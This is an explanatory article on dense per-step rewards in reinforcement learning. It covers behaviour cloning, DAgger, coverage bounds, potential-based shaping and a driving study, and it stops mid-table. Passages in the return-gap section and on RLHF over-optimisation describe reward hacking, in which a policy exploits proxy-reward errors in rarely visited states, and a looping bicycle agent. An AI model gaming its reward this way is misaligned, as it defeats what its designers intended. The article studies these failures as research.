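# Dense per-step rewards in reinforcement learning and their reliability in rarely visited states

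## Rewards, expert labels and unfamiliar states

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The state is the situation the agent faces at a given step, such as the position of a self-driving car or the condition of a patient in a program that recommends treatments. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The return is the total reward over a whole run, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives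 the usual formal account, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Here the return is a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, T, which makes the arithmetic easier and does not change the argument.

A robot has twenty steps to carry a parcel along a corridor to a desk ten squares away. It could receive a reward of 1 at the step when it reaches the desk and 0 at every other step. This reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero except at rare events, typically success at the end. A dense reward gives an informative score at every step or nearly every step. For the robot, it could be 1 minus a tenth of the distance to the desk, which gives 0.1 after the first square, 0.5 halfway, and 1 for every step spent at the desk. A robot that goes straight to the desk and stays there has a return of 1 under the sparse reward and 15.5 under the dense one.

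The difference matters most early in training. A robot that steps forwards and backwards at random reaches the desk within twenty steps in roughly one attempt in twenty, and with the sparse reward it learns nothing from the other nineteen. With the dense reward, even the first step forward scores higher than standing still.

A dense reward can also teach the agent what to do in situations that no expert has demonstrated, provided the score is right there. It may not be, because designers and training sets cover some states far better than others. An unfamiliar state (also called an out-of-distribution state) is one that is rare or absent in the data or tests used to develop a reward or a policy. Dense rewards are of interest in these states largely because the main alternative, copying an expert, works poorly in them.

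### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning trains a policy without a reward. Someone records an expert doing the task, and a supervised learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. Each recorded action is the label for the state in which the expert took it. This is useful because people can often demonstrate what they cannot easily write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

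Cloning an expert can fail because the policy's actions determine which states it meets next. When an image classifier mislabels a photograph, the mistake doesn't affect which photograph it gets next. But when a cloned driving policy drifts half a metre towards the verge, its view of the road changes. If the expert never drifted, the recordings don't show the right action for that view. The policy's next action is then closer to a guess, and a bad guess takes the car further from anything in the recordings.

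Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on this. Suppose that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, that the task lasts T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The bound grows with T² because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. With ε at 0.001, the extra cost can reach 10 in a task of 100 steps and 40 in a task of 200. The bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon (the number of steps).

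Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) soon proposed a remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It begins with ordinary cloning. The learner then runs its own policy, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. Over the rounds, the dataset comes to include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

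This improves the guarantee. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of *its own* states has an extra cost of at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Under some assumptions about the loss function, DAgger comes within a constant of that bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 5, the bound for the earlier example of 100 steps and an ε of 0.001 falls from 10 to 0.5. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the earlier one.

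Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the policy used a small version of the screen image to steer a kart along a track floating in space. Plain cloning did not improve as the human expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of Mario right up against one. The cloned policy often got him stuck there, while policies trained on states they had visited themselves eventually learned to get him out.

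*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding errors. However, DAgger needs an expert to be available. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for a human expert to give good corrections. The variant HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

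The quadratic bound became a standard argument for interactive methods of this kind. In 2024 Dylan Foster and co-authors argued that cloning can often avoid the quadratic growth without asking the expert anything more. Their argument counts errors per run instead of per step. Let δ be the probability that the clone departs from a deterministic expert anywhere in a run. A run without a departure has no extra cost, and a run with one has an extra cost of at most T, so the expected extra cost is at most Tδ. In the worst case δ equals Tε, which gives the old bound. But if one network chooses the action at every step, each demonstration gives it T labels. Training with the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability, then keeps δ below a level that falls with the number of demonstrations and does not rise with T. The extra cost therefore grows only in proportion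 to T. It need not grow with T at all if the total cost of a run has a fixed ceiling, as when the task either succeeds or fails.

The 2010 bound still holds, but the result changes the estimate of how small ε is for a given number of demonstrations. The result requires that the class of policies the network can represent is easy enough to learn and contains the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) deals with cases where the expert's policy is outside that class. For example, a humanoid robot cannot reproduce a human's movements exactly because its body is different, and neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove that error.

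Imitation is harder when actions are continuous. A clone can match an expert's choice of word or chess move exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for some tasks, the ratio of the clone's error in execution to its error on the expert's data grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for smooth, simple cloned policies, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid this exponential growth.

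*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) analyses two ways around this problem that do not require repeatedly querying the expert. In a stable system, the policy can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, so that small errors do not feed back into its decisions at every step. In a less stable system, the experimenter can add random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the recordings include recoveries from small disturbances. On a simulated humanoid, adding plain noise was more reliable than DAgger.

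So compounding error is less general than the 2010 bound suggested, and it is a weaker objection to cloning text than to cloning movement. *Physical AI* treats it as a question of whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up in execution. Noise widens that coverage, but only around the expert's usual path. It does not supply demonstrations of a car about to crash, and collecting those with an expert in the car would be dangerous.

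### A score for every state

A reward function assigns a number to any state, often taking the action into account as well, without needing an expert present. If a learner slides into a ditch that no demonstrator ever entered, the designer's formula for progress, speed and damage still scores each action the learner tries there. In a simulator, the learner can try many actions and keep those that score well. A driving study by Waymo, the self-driving car company, relies on this approach for situations with few human demonstrations.

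A reward helps with unfamiliar states only if the learner visits them, acts, and receives a score for the outcome. The negative results of Simchowitz and colleagues also apply to methods that infer a reward from the expert's recordings and never interact with the environment again.

Researchers have long made a related argument for inverse reinforcement learning, which learns the expert's reward instead of the expert's policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays valid, and that if new states appear, the reward "simply needs to be extended" to them. Extending it is harder than "simply" suggests. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that a reward can in principle transfer to new conditions, while a cloned policy remains tied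 to the old ones, but adds that demonstrations from a single environment do not determine the reward uniquely. Several rewards fit the same demonstrations equally well, and they can differ in a new environment.

The corridor robot shows how a reward can be defined in a state and still be wrong there. If the designer measures distance in a straight line, the reward is exactly as intended in the corridor, where this equals the distance the robot has to travel. But a side room might open next to the starting square, run parallel to the corridor, and end at a wall with the desk just behind it. A robot standing at that wall is one square from the desk in a straight line and scores 0.9 at every step, although it would have to return to the start before it could deliver the parcel. The reward therefore leads the policy trained on it to the wall, whereas a cloned policy would have no label to follow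 in the side room.

### The return gap

How much harm such errors do depends on how often the policy meets them. The true reward, r(s), is the score that would express what the designer wants in every state s. The proxy reward, r̂(s), is the one actually used in training, whether a person wrote it by hand or an algorithm fitted it to data. The reward error is the difference, e(s) = r̂(s) − r(s). (If the reward also depends on the action, s can stand for the state and action together.)

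Let dₜ(s) be the probability that the policy is in state s at step t. The expected reward at step t is the reward of each state times the probability of being there, added up over all states. Adding up the steps gives the two returns:

true return = Σₜ Σₛ dₜ(s) r(s)

predicted return = Σₜ Σₛ dₜ(s) r̂(s)

Both lines describe the same policy in the same environment, so the probabilities in them are the same. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

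predicted return − true return = Σₜ Σₛ dₜ(s) e(s) = T Σₛ d(s) e(s)

Here d(s), the policy's visitation distribution, is the average of dₜ(s) over the T steps, or the share of its time that the policy spends in state s. The formula is exact and has no term for the data used to build the reward. Because d(s) weights the error in each state, even an enormous error contributes nothing if the policy never enters that state, and a modest error in a state where it spends half its time adds half its size per step on average.

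What a developer can usually measure is the error on the reward's own training data. Let μ(s) be the share of those data that comes from state s. The mean training error is then ē = Σₛ μ(s)|e(s)|. To connect it with the return gap, multiply and divide each term by μ(s):

|return gap| ≤ T Σₛ d(s)|e(s)| = T Σₛ [d(s)/μ(s)] μ(s)|e(s)| ≤ T × C × ē

The coverage ratio C is the largest value of d(s)/μ(s) over all states s, where d(s) is how often the policy visits s and μ(s) is how often s appears in the training data. If the policy visits states about as often as they appear in the data, C is close to 1 and the training error is a reasonable estimate of the error in use. Otherwise, the error in use can be up to C times the training error.

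An example with just two kinds of state shows how large the factor can get.

| | Ordinary states | Rare states |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| True reward | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted reward | 1 | 5 |
| Share of the trained policy's steps | 50% | 50% |

On the training data the mean error is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, which would look very small in a test report. The trained policy spends half its steps in rare states, so its mean error is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is 500 times larger. Its predicted reward is 3 per step, but its true reward is 0.5. The coverage ratio is 0.5/0.001 = 500, so the bound is 500 × 0.005 = 2.5, equal to the policy's actual mean error.

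Training steers the policy towards the rare states because the model overestimates their reward. If the policy spends a fraction p of its steps in them, its predicted reward per step is 1 + 4p and its true reward is 1 − p. Increasing p therefore raises the predicted reward, which training maximises, but lowers the true reward. If training continued, it would push p towards 1, where the predicted reward is 5 and the true reward is 0. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high proxy reward through behaviour that earns a low true reward. If the model had predicted −5 in the rare states, its training error would have been the same 0.005, but the policy would have avoided them and earned a true reward of 1. Underestimates like this do harm only when they steer the policy away from good states.

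Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive the same identity for language models trained on human preferences, with whole answers in place of single steps. They describe a feedback loop in which the policy, as it improves, moves into regions where the reward model (a function fitted to data that predicts the reward) is less reliable, and further optimisation amplifies the errors. The result is usually called reward-model over-optimisation. Their bound replaces the largest ratio with an average of squared ratios, and the mean error with the root-mean-square error. In the example, this makes the coverage figure smaller, at about 15.8, and the training error larger, at about 0.158, but their product is again about 2.5. They also show that their coverage coefficient is at most the product of two parts, one for a change in users'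 prompts and one for a change in the policy's answers.

More data of the same kind may not help much. Chen and colleagues give an example with two options whose scores are noisy. The better option has an average score of 1 and the worse one has an average of 0, but the worse one appears in only one record. A learner that picks the option with the higher recorded average has at least a 7.5% chance of choosing the worse one, however many records of the better one it has. Their measure of coverage is based only on the best policy, so it rates these data as almost perfect even though they barely cover the option that the learner may wrongly pick. This is why the coverage ratio above uses the policy that training actually produces.

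I would not treat the ratio as something a developer can read off a dashboard, though.

If the policy visits a state that never appears in the training data, the ratio for that state is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. When states are camera images or long texts, almost every exact state is new, so the formula is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting their size.

### Three sources of failure

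A misspecified reward ranks some behaviour differently from the true reward. It can arise in three ways, which need different repairs.

Some rewards are wrong in familiar and unfamiliar states alike. If the designer rewards the corridor robot for turning its wheels, spinning on the spot scores as well as driving to the desk, whether the robot is in the corridor or the side room. Because the error is also large in ordinary states, watching a few ordinary runs will usually reveal it, and the designer can fix it by writing a different reward.

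Other rewards are correct wherever the designer tested them and wrong elsewhere. Straight-line distance, for example, is correct in the corridor and wrong in the side room, so no amount of testing in the corridor will reveal the fault. The error comes from the formula itself, which the designer wrote without considering side rooms, and not from an algorithm's bad estimate. To fix it, either someone must foresee the new states, or the agent must treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted only in the states the designer had in mind.

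A learned reward can also fail when it extrapolates beyond its training data. Suppose that people rate the robot's position at many points in the corridor and a neural network learns to predict their ratings. The network still produces a number in the side room, but that number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, with no ratings from that room to correct it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a standard result that, without distribution shift, the fitted model's average loss approaches the best its class of models can achieve as the number of human comparisons grows. That average covers only the kind of data people compared, which excludes the side room, so the result does not guarantee accurate rewards there.

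A low error on held-out data is therefore evidence against only one of these faults, a reward that is wrong everywhere. Either of the other two can still be present, as the figure of 0.005 in the example shows. A learned reward can be repaired directly by applying DAgger's idea to scores, which means running the policy, seeing which states it now reaches, and asking people to rate those states. New ratings can also expose a mistake in a hand-written reward, but someone still has to work out the correct formula.

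## A simulated bicycle and rewards for progress

The simplest dense reward for a task with a destination is a bonus for getting closer to it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried this bonus on a simulated bicycle, and at first the agent learned to ride in circles.

The agent had to learn to balance before it could go anywhere. Randløv (1998) describes this stage in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel*. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of the lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight sideways. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. Agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds, and in one run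 the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres.

The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward that follows from each action in each state. After each step, it moves the Q-value of the action just taken towards the reward received plus the Q-value of the next action. The λ stands for a rule that shares each correction with earlier actions, because a fall usually results from several movements.

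The second task was to ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. A penalty for falling doesn't indicate where the goal is, so Randløv and Alstrøm used shaping, an idea from animal training that the psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced with pigeons. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot, the trainer first gives it food for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, and finally only for a peck. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding rewards to the task's own reward to guide the agent. However, a fixed formula keeps rewarding the same behaviour for as long as training lasts, while a pigeon trainer stops rewarding a turn of the head once the bird has learned it.

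### Why circling paid

The first bonus rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but the experimenters "did not punish it for driving away from it", according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose the bonus is one point for every metre the bicycle gains on the goal, with no penalty for moving away. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight to it earns 1,000 points, and only once. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half, so each lap earns about 60 points. After 17 laps, or about 3.2 kilometres, it has about 1,020 points and can keep earning more.

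A penalty for each step doesn't necessarily fix this. In Klassen's smaller example, every step loses the agent 1 point, a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back together earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the agent can earn more by going back and forth indefinitely than by finishing.

The same bonus also fails with newer algorithms. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave it to agents in two small grid worlds, training them with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. None of the 20 agents learned to reach the goal, and nearly all their final test runs contained loops.

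Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined task, using one neural network for balance and another for steering. According to Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, this took 1,700 practice rides, and the bicycle still couldn't ride in a straight line. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) reports that, about twenty years after Randløv and Alstrøm's work, newer algorithms taught a single agent to balance and steer without any shaping.

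### Paying for changes in potential

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which bonuses avoid this problem. Their result uses discounting, which multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1.

The designer first chooses a potential Φ(s), which can be any function that gives each state a number. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

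F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The theorem is that adding F to the task's reward leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses. Over three steps, with each bonus discounted according to when it arrives, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over T steps, the same cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same.

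Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, a lap now earns 60 points while approaching the goal and loses 60 while moving away. Klassen's step forward and step back total (3 − 1) + (−3 − 1) = −2, the same as without shaping.

With discounting, a bicycle can still collect points by circling. If γ is 0.99, a bicycle 1,000 metres from the goal earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points for a step that leaves its distance unchanged. If it circles at that distance for ever, its discounted total is 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. Riding to the goal earns the same discounted total in bonuses, so only the task's own reward separates the two policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common statement that a loop earns no shaping reward. Individual steps around the loop may well earn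 something, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any added term that does not have this form, there is some environment in which it can make a worse policy optimal. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If a bonus adds up to more than zero around some loop, one can build a task in which going round the loop is slightly worse than stopping, but the bonus makes it the better choice. Similarly, a total below zero can make stopping the better choice in a task where the loop is worth taking. If the total is zero around every loop, the bonus for a journey depends only on its start and end, like the height gained on a walk, so it is a difference in potential.

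So a designer who knows nothing about the environment needs this form, but it isn't necessary in every task. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who knows how likely each action is to lead to each state can find other harmless terms, such as a bonus whose expected value is the same for every action in every state.

### Wrong potentials in rarely visited states

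The proof holds even when the potential is misleading. The straight-line score, for example, gave the corridor robot a reward of 0.9 at every step it stood at the wall in the side room. If the designer goes back to the sparse reward and uses that score only as a potential, the robot gains a total of 0.9 on its way to the wall and nothing for staying there. It loses the 0.9 when it leaves the room or the run ends, so its return is 0, compared with 1 for delivering the parcel.

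The same holds for an error of any size in any state, however rarely the designer's tests reached it. If a state's potential is 5 too high, the agent gains an extra 5γ on entering and loses 5 on leaving one step later, and these cancel after discounting. An ordinary bonus that is 5 too high gives the agent an extra 5 on every visit, which drew the policy into the rare states in the earlier two-state example. An error in a potential adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the coverage ratio doesn't affect which policy is best.

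Potentials are therefore well suited to hints that may be wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potential from a model that interprets images, and relies on the guarantee, which holds even if the model's judgements are wrong. A progress score learned from video could be used in the same way. The potential can even change during training, provided that each bonus evaluates s with the potential in use when the agent leaves s, and s′ with the potential in use when it arrives at s′.

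The guarantee covers only the added term, though. It preserves whatever the task's own reward favours, including any mistakes in it.

It also allows a lot of wasted training. The corridor robot still gets a reward of about 0.1 for each step towards the wall, so it may explore the side room many times before it finds the desk. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit and steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

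### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, showed what the potential does during learning. Take two agents that learn Q-values and go through the same experiences. The first receives the shaping bonus. The second doesn't, but its initial Q-value for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). After each step, Q-learning (a close relative of Sarsa) corrects the two agents' Q-values in proportion to these errors:

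with the bonus: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

with the higher start: r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Here r is the task's reward, a is the action taken, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Multiplying out the second line gives the first, so both agents make the same correction every time. Their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values behaves identically in both cases.

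A potential is thus a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. The guess soon stops mattering in states the agent visits often, but it still largely determines the Q-values in rarely visited states, so mistakes last longest there.

It also matters whether the potential is too high or too low. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must find a goal. If the initial Q-values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose Q-values have not yet been lowered. A potential that is too low in unfamiliar states can therefore keep the agent out of them for a very long time.

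Wiewiora's proof applies to agents that store a separate Q-value for each state and action. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds exactly for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

### What happens in a limited training run

The theorem ranks policies by their full returns, but a training algorithm has only a limited number of steps and reacts to individual rewards as they arrive. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect of this difference. In one of their tasks, an agent that sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it must cross a line of lava through a single gap, and stepping into the lava ends the run. They trained ten agents on each of the following rewards and counted an agent as having failed to learn if its final success rate was below 10%.

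| Reward | Final success rate | Agents that never learned | Early runs ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| With straight-line distance as a potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| With shortest-path distance as a potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| With a bonus for progress, no charge for retreat | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

The guarantee holds for both potentials, but only the one that took the lava into account helped. The straight-line potential, like the one in the corridor robot's side room, rewards movement toward the barrier and doesn't account for the gap. Its average success over training differed too little from that of the sparse reward to rule out chance.

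The deaths occur because a final state must have a potential of zero, while every other square has a negative potential. Stepping into the lava therefore raises the potential. Halfway to the goal, that step earns a bonus of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole run, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent burns or arrives, so dying is never optimal. But early in training, the policy is close to random and responds to the bonus for each step. The guarantee covers the policy that training should eventually find but not the damage done before then, which is a serious gap for a physical robot.

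The researchers also found failures they couldn't explain. When a wall replaced the lava and the agent could see only a 5-by-5 area of squares, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 with the sparse reward did. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small reward for each step spent far from the goal, similar to the bicycle's 10 points. They added a constant to the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still failed.

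The designer must set the final potential to zero, however. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the designer keeps these potentials, entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ extends the rule to runs that stop because time is up. The last state of such a run must have zero potential, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in the middle of other runs.

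Even an ideal potential can fail if the agent's initial Q-values don't suit it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The best action in any state then earns exactly zero, and every other action earns less. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 overestimates every action, so it has to try them all, possibly several times. One that starts at −1 may settle on whichever poor action it tries first, because the result raises that action's Q-value above the others.

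More generally, if all Q-values start at the same number Q₀, the first try of an action raises its Q-value only if the task's reward plus the bonus exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. If the task's reward is −1 per step, a small bonus for progress may not raise the Q-value of a good step.

As a remedy, Müller and Kudenko add a constant c to the potential of every non-final state, which changes the reward of each step between those states by −(1 − γ)c. The designer can choose c to cancel both the step penalty and the effect of the initial Q-values. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, cancelling the penalty of 1 per step gave the most reliable learning. The drawback is a large jump in potential when a run ends. In one version of the grid task, some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier run had timed out.

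### Running robots

Most of this evidence comes from small grids. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two kinds of shaping on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to run at a commanded speed. Their baseline reward was for following commands, staying within joint and motor limits, and not falling. To this they added three common hints, for keeping the body upright, holding it at a height of 0.60 metres, and moving the legs symmetrically. The robot received the hints directly as rewards at every step in one version, and only the changes in them in the other.

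The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the direct version and ended with a slightly higher baseline return. Its clearer advantage was that it was easier to tune. When the researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based version changed much less. With large weights, the direct version followed the hint but ran less well. The hint to stay upright did the most harm, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. At normal weights, the direct version ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the hint specified, while the potential-based version settled at 0.639 metres.

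This was not quite a test of the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the bonus made training unstable and left it out there. They kept a discount factor of 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. The bonus they used can be split into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The guarantee applies only to the part in square brackets. The rest is an ordinary direct reward at one hundredth of its usual weight, which can in principle still change the optimal policy.

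Later results are mixed. *MAPL* (2026), a method that learns locomotion rewards from preferences, did better on all four of its tasks when it rewarded changes in potential, but doing the same often made two competing methods unstable or caused them to stop improving early.

Direct rewards remain common in robotics. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes engineers writing each reward term and tuning its weight by hand, and presents potential-based rewards as a more recent alternative. One reason direct rewards remain common is that designers want many of these terms to change which gait is best. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot to walk and handle objects, penalises slipping feet and collisions, and *FORGE* (2026) rewards a humanoid for the timing of its steps and the path of its hands. If the designers turned the penalty for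 slipping into a difference in potential, the theorem implies that it would not affect the optimal gait. Potentials also don't suit a penalty on motor force, which depends on the action, because Φ depends only on the state.

Such robots often have no simple, trusted reward whose optimal policies potential-based shaping could preserve. Parcel delivery can be judged by whether the parcel arrives, but "walk well" has no such test, and the weighted sum of reward terms is the robot's only definition of the task.

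Rewards written by language models usually lack the guarantee too, because the generated code need not take the required form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges this about its own generated rewards and notes that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or delay finishing the task. Giving the bonus only once per milestone stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which route the agent prefers.

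## Driving rewards in situations with few human demonstrations

Nobody has a complete formula for driving well, but there are millions of recordings of people doing it. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Behavior Cloned Soft Actor-Critic (BC-SAC), which uses such recordings to teach a policy ordinary driving and adds a simple reward for staying clear of other vehicles and the road edge. Driving models have changed a lot since 2022, but the study is still an unusually clear test of whether a reward can teach driving where demonstrations are scarce, because it compared imitation, reward and the two combined on the same scenarios, sorted by difficulty.

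### An objective with two terms

BC-SAC looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E_D[log π(a|s)]

The reward term, on the left, is the expected discounted reward when the policy drives in simulation. The imitation term, on the right, is ordinary behaviour cloning. It is the average log probability that the policy gives to the human driver's action in the recorded data, D. The constant λ sets the weight of the imitation term.

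The reward term is averaged over the states the policy reaches through its own driving, while the imitation term is averaged only over recorded states. If many recordings show drivers moving left early to pass a double-parked van, the imitation term makes steering left more likely. But if the policy steers late and ends up half a metre from the van, where no recorded driver has been, only the reward term shows which actions widen the gap.

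The reward therefore becomes the main influence in unfamiliar states, even though no rule detects them. Imitation still has some indirect effect there, because the same network chooses the action in every state and applies some of what it learned from the recordings.

Soft actor-critic, the reinforcement learning algorithm in BC-SAC, trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions with high Q-values, with a bonus for varied choices. Lu and colleagues alternated between imitation and reward updates at a ratio of one to eight.

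### A reward made of two distances

The reward is the sum of two penalties:

collision penalty = min(d − 1, 0)

road-edge penalty = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, negative on the road and positive off it. A car with at least a metre of clearance on all sides scores 0. If it passes 40 centimetres from another vehicle it scores −0.6, and if it touches the vehicle it scores −1. A car on the road edge also scores −1, and one a metre or more beyond it scores −2.

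A simulator can compute both distances in any state, even for a car sliding backwards across a junction, because it always has the map and every vehicle's position and outline.

The reward is informative only near danger. Its highest value is 0, which a car can get by driving perfectly or by parking in an empty lane, so it would be wrong as a full description of driving even in ordinary states. Lu and colleagues accepted this because they expected imitation to teach everything except safety. They therefore did not have to write a complete driving reward, which is an unsolved problem.

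### Sorting scenarios by difficulty

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, split into 10-second segments, 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. The recordings contained positions but not pedal or steering inputs, so the researchers calculated the steering and acceleration that would have produced each of the car's movements.

The rarity of a situation is hard to measure directly, so the researchers used difficulty as a stand-in. They trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labeled driving segments to predict whether one of Waymo's planning programs would have a collision or near miss when driving the segment in simulation. They used it to rank another 4 million segments and selected the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%, each with its own training and test data. The test set for the hardest 1% had about 1,200 segments.

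In the simulator, other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the policy did. A run counted as a failure if the car ever touched anything or left the drivable surface. The researchers trained each method three times with different random seeds.

Besides cloning and reward alone, they tested an adversarial imitation method called MGAIL. It lets the policy drive in simulation and trains it to make its states and actions resemble the human's, but it has no explicit penalty for a crash. The methods generally did best when they trained on the hardest tenth of the segments, with these failure rates:

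| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenarios | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
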